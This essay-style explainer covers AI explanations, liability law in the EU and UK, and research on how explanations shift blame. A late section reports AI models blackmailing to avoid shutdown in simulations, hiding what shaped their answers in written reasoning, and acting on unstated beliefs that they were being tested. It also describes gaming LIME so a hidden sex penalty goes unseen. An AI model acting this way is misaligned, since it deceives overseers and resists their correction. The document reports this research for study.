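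According to *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers, the deployer of an AI system answers the affected person, while the provider supplies the necessary information through its instructions for use. The provider has no duty to answer the person directly. Its duty to supply information is in the postponed chapter of the Act, so if Article 86 already applies, deployers owe explanations now, but providers have no matching duty to help them until December 2027.

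In the meantime, a lender has to get what it needs by contract, for example by requiring the supplier to keep old versions and rerun a disputed case on request. A large bank may be able to insist on this, but a small lender that buys a standard service will probably have to accept the supplier's terms. It can instead choose a simpler model that it runs itself, and it has a good reason to, because it can't use complexity as an excuse under the GDPR.

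### Shifting the burden of proof

Legislators can also respond to opacity by changing who has to prove what. The Product Liability Directive (EU) 2024/2853 does this for defective products, and it now expressly covers software and AI systems. It applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. Liability is strict, but injured people still have to prove a defect, the damage and a causal link between them.

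Suppose a diabetes app recommends far too much insulin and a patient ends up in hospital. The directive helps the patient in several steps:

1. If the patient presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
2. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the app was defective. It presumes the same if the app broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
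3. Even after disclosure, technical complexity may make the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove. The court then has to presume whichever of them the patient can't prove, as long as the patient shows that it is likely.
4. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

The directive's preamble adds that a claimant can show this difficulty without explaining the AI system's particular characteristics or how they get in the way of proof. Under the ordinary rule, patients may lose because they can't see into an opaque model, but under this one the manufacturer may lose if it can't explain what happened. The manufacturer can defend itself if, for example, its logs show that the patient entered the wrong glucose reading, but it will struggle if it kept no records. The directive doesn't require anyone to build an explainable model, but it makes a claim harder to defend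 when the model can't be explained.

Even with these presumptions, a patient has to show that a defect is likely, which will be hard if the app made a single odd recommendation and works well for everyone else. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination, so the loan applicant could not use it to claim for a wrongful refusal of credit.

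The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 for claims based on fault, would have covered more of these cases. Discrimination in recruitment was one example the Commission had in mind. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. They could also have presumed that a company's breach of a relevant duty of care influenced the system's output, if the claimant proved the breach and the influence was reasonably likely. April would still have had to prove the breach and show that the output harmed her, but she would not have had to trace the breach through the model to her place in the ranking. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

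Politicians are now debating whether to try again. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the gaps left by the withdrawal. Jahangir reports that recent incidents with AI agents have intensified the debate. Some of the concern is about harm that systems cause during testing, before they go on sale. The product liability rules help little in such cases, because a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service.

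The refused applicant has a smaller version of the same advantage under the GDPR, which gives people a right to compensation for damage caused by a breach. The applicant must prove that the lender breached the regulation, for instance by using an inaccurate debt figure, and that this caused damage. The lender then escapes liability only if it proves that it was not in any way responsible. This means the lender would have to show where the €10,000 came from, without the applicant having to find out which clerk typed it.

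### A British proposal to start with the developers

In September 2026 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights proposed dealing with the problem earlier in the supply chain. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, it complained that large developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems. Deployers often have fewer resources and are less able to spot or prevent harm. The committee wants responsibility to rest with those best placed to prevent harm. The law firm Enyo Law notes in *Liability in the age of AI* that no single party can see the whole supply chain. A developer may not know how a lender will use its model, and the lender may not know how the developer trained it.

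In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee calls for everyone who designs, develops or deploys AI systems to have a duty of due diligence, with requirements that depend on their role and the seriousness of the risk. High-risk systems would need approval before use. A single regulator would receive people's concerns, set transparency requirements and have the power to punish wrongdoing. The committee also wants stronger rules on automated decisions, and says that the mere presence of a "human in the loop" doesn't amount to meaningful human involvement. Under that standard, a lender couldn't avoid the rules by having an officer approve every refusal without reading it.

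The proposed duty to explain is less demanding in one respect than the European ones. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that organisations whose systems significantly affect people would have to say when they use AI and give "a full and comprehensible explanation of what it is being used for". A lender could satisfy this by writing "we use AI to estimate whether you will repay", which doesn't explain why an applicant was refused. Disclosure would still help, because many people never learn that a machine was involved and so can't ask for an explanation.

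The proposals are not law, and the government had two months to respond to them. If Parliament adopted them, a regulator could question the developer about its training data before any lender used the model. Under the European duties to explain, the questions usually begin with an applicant who has been refused and is persistent enough to challenge the decision.

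## How explanations change who gets blamed

*The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) argues that post hoc explanations can work against accountability. They could lead people to blame the machine, or the person it turned down, whereas supporters of XAI hope explanations will help people trace responsibility back to the developers and companies behind a system. Designers stand to gain if blame shifts away from them, and they also decide which explanations people see.

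### Three ways to misplace blame

The argument about machines starts from the philosopher Scanlon's account of blame, in which people blame someone whose reasons for acting fall short of what others may expect. A system that writes "we refused because you changed jobs recently" seems to have had a reason and acted on it. It also seems answerable in Shoemaker's sense, since it can cite reasons. People tend to think that anyone who acts for reasons acts intentionally, and they may also assume that a system able to explain itself could have avoided the mistake. Lima and colleagues don't think that machines deserve blame, but they worry that people will blame the machines anyway and pay less attention to the developers.

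The argument about decision subjects starts from meaningful human control, which requires somebody to understand the system well enough to answer for what it does. An explanation written for a loan applicant seems to give the applicant that understanding. Suppose a lender refuses an application and writes that an income of €42,500 would have been enough. Six months later the applicant tries again with their income unchanged, and the lender refuses again. A relative who read the first letter might well think the applicant knew what to do and didn't do it.

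The applicant has much less control than the letter suggests. Few people can raise their income by €2,500 at will, and this applicant would lose the points for time in the job by changing employer to do so. The lender may also raise the threshold in the meantime. Lima and colleagues give the example of a bank that tells people they lack collateral, which may be true but gives them nothing useful to do.

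The wording of counterfactuals makes this worse. The usual methods vary the applicant's figures and hold the lender's conduct fixed. The clerk's typing error would therefore produce the explanation "with €2,000 less debt you would have been approved", as if the applicant had borrowed too much. The lender would also have approved the loan if it had checked the file or kept the threshold at 27, but a program that searches only over income, tenure and debt cannot produce either explanation.

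Lima and colleagues borrow the term "agency laundering" from Rubel and colleagues to describe distancing oneself from a morally suspect decision by attributing it to an algorithm. Designers can use explanations to do this by emphasising either the machine's reasoning or the choices open to the applicant. But people could misplace blame even if no designer intended it.

### Do explanations make people blame the machine?

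The 2022 paper draws on philosophy and on earlier research into how people blame machines and use explanations, but contains no experiment of its own. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023), by three of the same researchers, later tested part of the 2022 paper's argument by showing short stories to 1,153 people in the United States. In the first study, a company's AI system rejects a software developer called Taylor. Some participants read no explanation, some read that she lacked the necessary experience, and some read that the system had rejected her because she is a woman. In the other two studies, a hospital's system classifies Taylor as a non-critical patient, and she either recovers or dies. Participants rated from 0 to 6 how much blame the system, its developer and the organisation using it deserved.

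The table gives partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that goes with the type of explanation.

| Study | Participants | Blame for the AI system | Blame for the developer | Blame for the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 209 | 0.01 (not significant) | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Hospital | 406 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Hospital, with race as well as gender | 538 | 0.00 (not significant) | 0.07 | 0.01 |

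Nearly all of these effects came from the discriminatory explanations. When the researchers pooled the three studies, ordinary explanations did not change how much anyone was blamed. Discriminatory explanations increased blame for the developer and, to a lesser extent, the organisation, but barely changed blame for the machine.

These results count against the first step of the argument. Participants noticed that the system had given an explanation, so the explanations were noticeable enough to have an effect. But each explanation was a single sentence, read by onlookers. A chatbot that defends a refusal over several pages might seem much more like an agent. In a master's thesis that combines the argument with the experiments, Camilo Lima (2023) concludes that explainability alone doesn't change whom people hold responsible, but that particular kinds of explanation do.

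People can blame a machine without being given an explanation of its behaviour. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants read about a user who told an AI system to make money, and the system did so by hacking bank accounts. Participants judged the system more severely than the user on every measure, including blame and foreseeability. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2020) surveyed 3,315 US residents about responsibility and punishment for AI systems, robots and the people behind them. Lima and colleagues later summarised the result as showing that people want to hold such systems responsible while knowing that it isn't feasible.

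It is less clear that blaming the machine reduces the blame others receive. In the 2023 experiments, participants who thought machines could be blamed gave developers slightly more blame than other participants did. But they rated each party separately, so they could blame everyone heavily. A jury that has to divide 100% of the fault must assign less to one party if it assigns more to another.

### Can the blame end up with the person harmed?

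Lima and colleagues did not ask how much blame Taylor deserved, so they left the second step of their argument untested. The question would have been easy to add, and interesting because the ordinary explanation in the hiring study was that Taylor lacked experience.

The closest evidence comes from *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, in which 199 mock jurors each divided the fault in two cases among the victim, the company that deployed an AI system, the system's user and the system itself. Just over a third gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

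One juror first assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. The second time, the juror assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user. The company's share fell even though the juror no longer blamed its AI. If the loss were $100,000 and the law simply deducted the victim's share, the victim would receive $75,000 instead of $90,000.

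In 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI (73%), the victim, the user or both took on part of the AI's blame. This is partly because the other three shares must add up to 100% once the AI's share is removed. After adjusting for that, the victim's or user's share still rose in 26 of 95 verdicts (27%), including 13 in which the victim's share rose.

The jurors saw no explanations from the AI, and in some cases the victims had contributed to the harm. In one case, a woman's online videos had allowed someone to clone a voice, and her husband had paid a ransom without checking that the kidnapping was real. The experiment shows that blame can shift from a machine to the person it harmed, at least when that person could have acted differently. A counterfactual explanation tells everyone who reads it what the applicant could have done differently. Researchers could test whether it also shifts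 blame to the applicant by showing people the loan refusal with no explanation, with the sentence about €42,500, or with a sentence about the unchecked file, and asking how much the applicant is to blame.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish's term "moral crumple zone" comes from the part of a car that buckles in a crash to protect the people inside. The human nearest to a failed system protects the technology and the company behind it by absorbing the blame. At the lender, that human is the loan officer who signed the refusal, who may be the only person the applicant has dealt with. Lima and colleagues describe users like the officer as awkwardly placed, because they have power over decision subjects but depend on designers.

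An explanation can expose the officer to more blame. If the screen showed the contributions of −4, −4 and −2, the officer can no longer say that nobody could have known, even with fifty files to clear that day. But Lima and colleagues cite an early study in which people blamed a machine's users less when the machine explained why it had made a mistake.

Their experiments only partly support Elish's idea of the crumple zone. When Taylor died, blame for the hospital rose more (partial eta squared of 0.07 and 0.08) than blame for the developer (0.02 and 0.03), so the party closer to the harm did get more of the blame. But the hospital had chosen to use the system and had left a woman with heart attack symptoms waiting for eight hours. It had far more control than a loan officer who has to use whatever the lender has bought, and much of the blame may have been fair. A test of the crumple zone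 would need to name an individual employee and vary how much that person could have done.

### Making an unfair model look fair

The output of a complex system usually has many plausible explanations, depending on the training data, the method and other choices the developer makes. Raidl, Bordt and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, explain that the designers' choice of explanation matters more when people's interests conflict. A doctor, a patient and a programmer all want a cancer test to work, so they share an interest in a good explanation of its results. A lender and a refused applicant, however, have opposing interests.

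SHAP compares the applicant with a reference point that the lender chooses. Suppose the applicant has been in the job for only three years because they spent time caring for a relative, and suspects that the lender penalises carers. The lender could use its choice of reference point to avoid a complaint without lying.

| Compared with | Income | Years in job | Debt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
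| The average applicant (€45,000, five years, €8,000 of debt) | −4 | −4 | −2 | −10 |
| The average first-time borrower (€46,000, three years, €6,000 of debt) | −4.8 | 0 | −4 | −8.8 |

Both rows are correct and lead to a score of 28. But the second row makes it seem that years in the job played no part, although one more year would still have secured the loan. A carer who received only the second row would probably drop the complaint.

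Explanations can also be deliberately deceptive. LIME examines a model by running it on artificial variations of a case. A lender that wanted to hide a penalty for women could build a system that recognises these artificial cases and answers them with a harmless formula, while applying the penalty to real applications. LIME would then accurately describe the harmless formula but miss the penalty.

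Raidl and colleagues doubt that anyone can test whether explanations are correct. They think auditors can at best check whether an explanation is consistent with the prediction, which would miss the more sophisticated tricks. This seems too pessimistic about counterfactuals, which are easy to check. The problem also matters less if auditors test the decisions directly. They can submit real applications with only the sex changed, which look like ordinary ones and have a fair chance of exposing a penalty based on sex. Raidl and colleagues also favour testing the systems over relying on explanations, and suggest that interpretable models may be another solution.

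### Explained decisions and fewer appeals

Even an honest explanation may affect whether people object. In November 2026, ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* reported a study by University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. The researchers asked 859 adults in the UK to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group read how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third was given no explanation. All participants answered on a seven-point scale.

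| Measure | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked), 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

According to one study, explanations built trust mainly by making the process feel fair. Feeling respected was the most important part of this sense of fairness and accounted for 61–72% of the link between explanations and trust.

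On a favourable reading, people who lose a case can accept the result if the court treats them properly, which includes giving them an explanation. Some of the appeals they then drop were hopeless, so everyone saves time and money. On a less favourable reading, the court has discouraged people from seeking a remedy. Respectful treatment can make a wrong decision easier to accept as well as a right one, and the participants who learned how the AI worked in general learned nothing about their own case that could show the ruling was sound.

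The fall in the intention to appeal is consistent with both interpretations. Suppose, for example, that 100 of 1,000 refusals are wrong, and that without explanations, half of the people wrongly refused and half of those correctly refused appeal.

| | Appeals against wrong refusals | Appeals against correct refusals | All appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| An explanation that lets people check the decision | 80 | 200 | 280 |
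| An explanation that only reassures them | 30 | 270 | 300 |

Appeals fall by a similar amount in both cases, but the first explanation leads to 30 more appeals from people with a good case and the second to 20 fewer. A court or lender that measures only trust and the number of complaints can't tell which kind of explanation it is using. To find out, it would have to compare people who received correct decisions with people who received wrong ones, for example by having an independent panel review a sample of both.

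Explanations have a limited ability to reconcile people to losing. In the Dublin study, the average intention to appeal stayed above the midpoint of the scale. In an experiment with 929 people, the psychologist Christina Pfeuffer and co-authors varied the outcome and transparency of AI decisions about allocating resources. Whether the outcome was favourable predicted perceived fairness and trust better than any other single factor.

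All these participants judged imaginary cases. People who might really lose their home or custody of a child may be harder to reassure, or may be too exhausted to appeal, whatever the court tells them. The Nuffield Foundation's review *AI and justice* (July 2026) found no study of how AI-assisted processes in the UK justice system had affected the people whose cases went through them.

### Reasons written by language models

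A language model can write a fluent reason for any decision, and the person affected will find it hard to tell whether that reason influenced the result. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic planted hints in exam-style questions to test whether models' written reasoning included what influenced their answers. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%. A more recent example is Claude Opus 4.6, which had unstated beliefs that researchers were testing it.

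AI systems can also be frank in their written reasoning. In simulations that Lynch and colleagues ran in 2025, AI systems with ordinary business goals resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. In their reasoning, they acknowledged that this was unethical and called it necessary. A damaging admission in a model's reasoning therefore deserves to be taken seriously, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that the model did nothing wrong.

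*Follow the Norm* shows how easily a company can change the reasons a model gives. Nguyen and colleagues gave their three models 100 dilemmas, such as one in which an AI administrator discovers that favouritism decided an appointment. They combined three versions of each model with three kinds of instructions. Two researchers then classified the main reason in each of 20 answers per combination, without knowing which combination an answer came from.

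With neutral instructions, the original LLaMA model cited safety rules in 40% of answers and moral principles in another 40%. After training on rules rewritten to favour self-interest, it gave self-interested reasons in 85%. When prompted to value honesty and fairness, the retrained model cited moral principles in every answer. The original model also gave self-interested reasons in 85% of answers when given the opposite prompt. The samples were small (85% is 17 of 20 answers). The other two models shifted in the same direction, but Qwen shifted less, and Pixtral often produced incoherent answers.

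The experiment shows that when a refused applicant reads a high-minded reason, that reason may come from one line in the lender's prompt. The person who wrote that line is then among those who should answer for the refusal. Nguyen and colleagues therefore want companies to document their training data and prompts and to keep the reasons their models give. The experiment does not measure faithfulness, because a prompt that changes the stated reason may also change the decision. In one dilemma, the retrained model hid the executives' interference, which the original model had revealed.

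In the study, the models trained on self-interest also stated their positions most explicitly and consistently. A well-organised defence of a bad decision is harder to contest than a muddled one because its flaws are harder to see, and the applicant is more likely to take it as authoritative.

### Remedies, and the case for better explanations

Lima and colleagues propose several remedies:

- Before building a system, developers should ask whether it needs to explain itself, and they should prefer interpretable models to post hoc explanations.
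- Explanations should not present the machine as an agent, and the law might require a statement that it has no intentions.
- Developers should test explanations on the people who will use them or be subject to the decisions.
- Binding law should settle the duties of designers, users and decision subjects in advance, because companies can use voluntary ethics to fend off regulation.

Using interpretable models helps people find errors that an opaque model would hide, but it doesn't stop anyone from blaming the applicant. The lender's formula is fully interpretable and still produces the sentence about €42,500.

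Telling people that the machine has no intentions may not achieve much either. In their third study, Lima and colleagues told some participants that the system had learned without explicit rules from its developer, and this barely changed how autonomous they thought it was. If such a statement does change people's views, it could do harm. The mock jurors stopped blaming the AI once they learned that it couldn't be at fault, and many of them shifted part of its share of the blame to the victim.

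The law therefore also has to assign the machine's share of the fault to someone. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* discusses treating the AI like an employee, whose fault American courts add to the employer's. In a Pennsylvania case, a jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer, and the court held the employer liable for the combined 64%. Under such a rule, the lender would pay for whatever share of the fault jurors assigned to its system. A 2026 Colorado law takes a similar approach to discrimination through automated decisions by dividing fault between developers and deployers.

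One reply to Lima and colleagues is that all their examples are bad explanations, and that the answer is to give good ones. Their own experiments support this reply. Participants who learned that the system had rejected Taylor because she was a woman put more blame on the developer and the company, the parties who could have prevented the rejection. Explanations are supposed to help accountability by directing blame in this way, and no one in the study could have done so without the explanation.

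But the experimenters wrote that explanation, and a company would have been very unlikely to send it. A good explanation for the refused applicant would include the facts that the lender recorded a €10,000 debt without checking it and raised the threshold from 27 to 30 in March. Either fact would draw attention to the lender, so the lender has a strong reason to write about the applicant's income instead. The reply is right that explanations need not mislead anyone about blame, but it works only if someone other than the lender can decide what the letter must contain.
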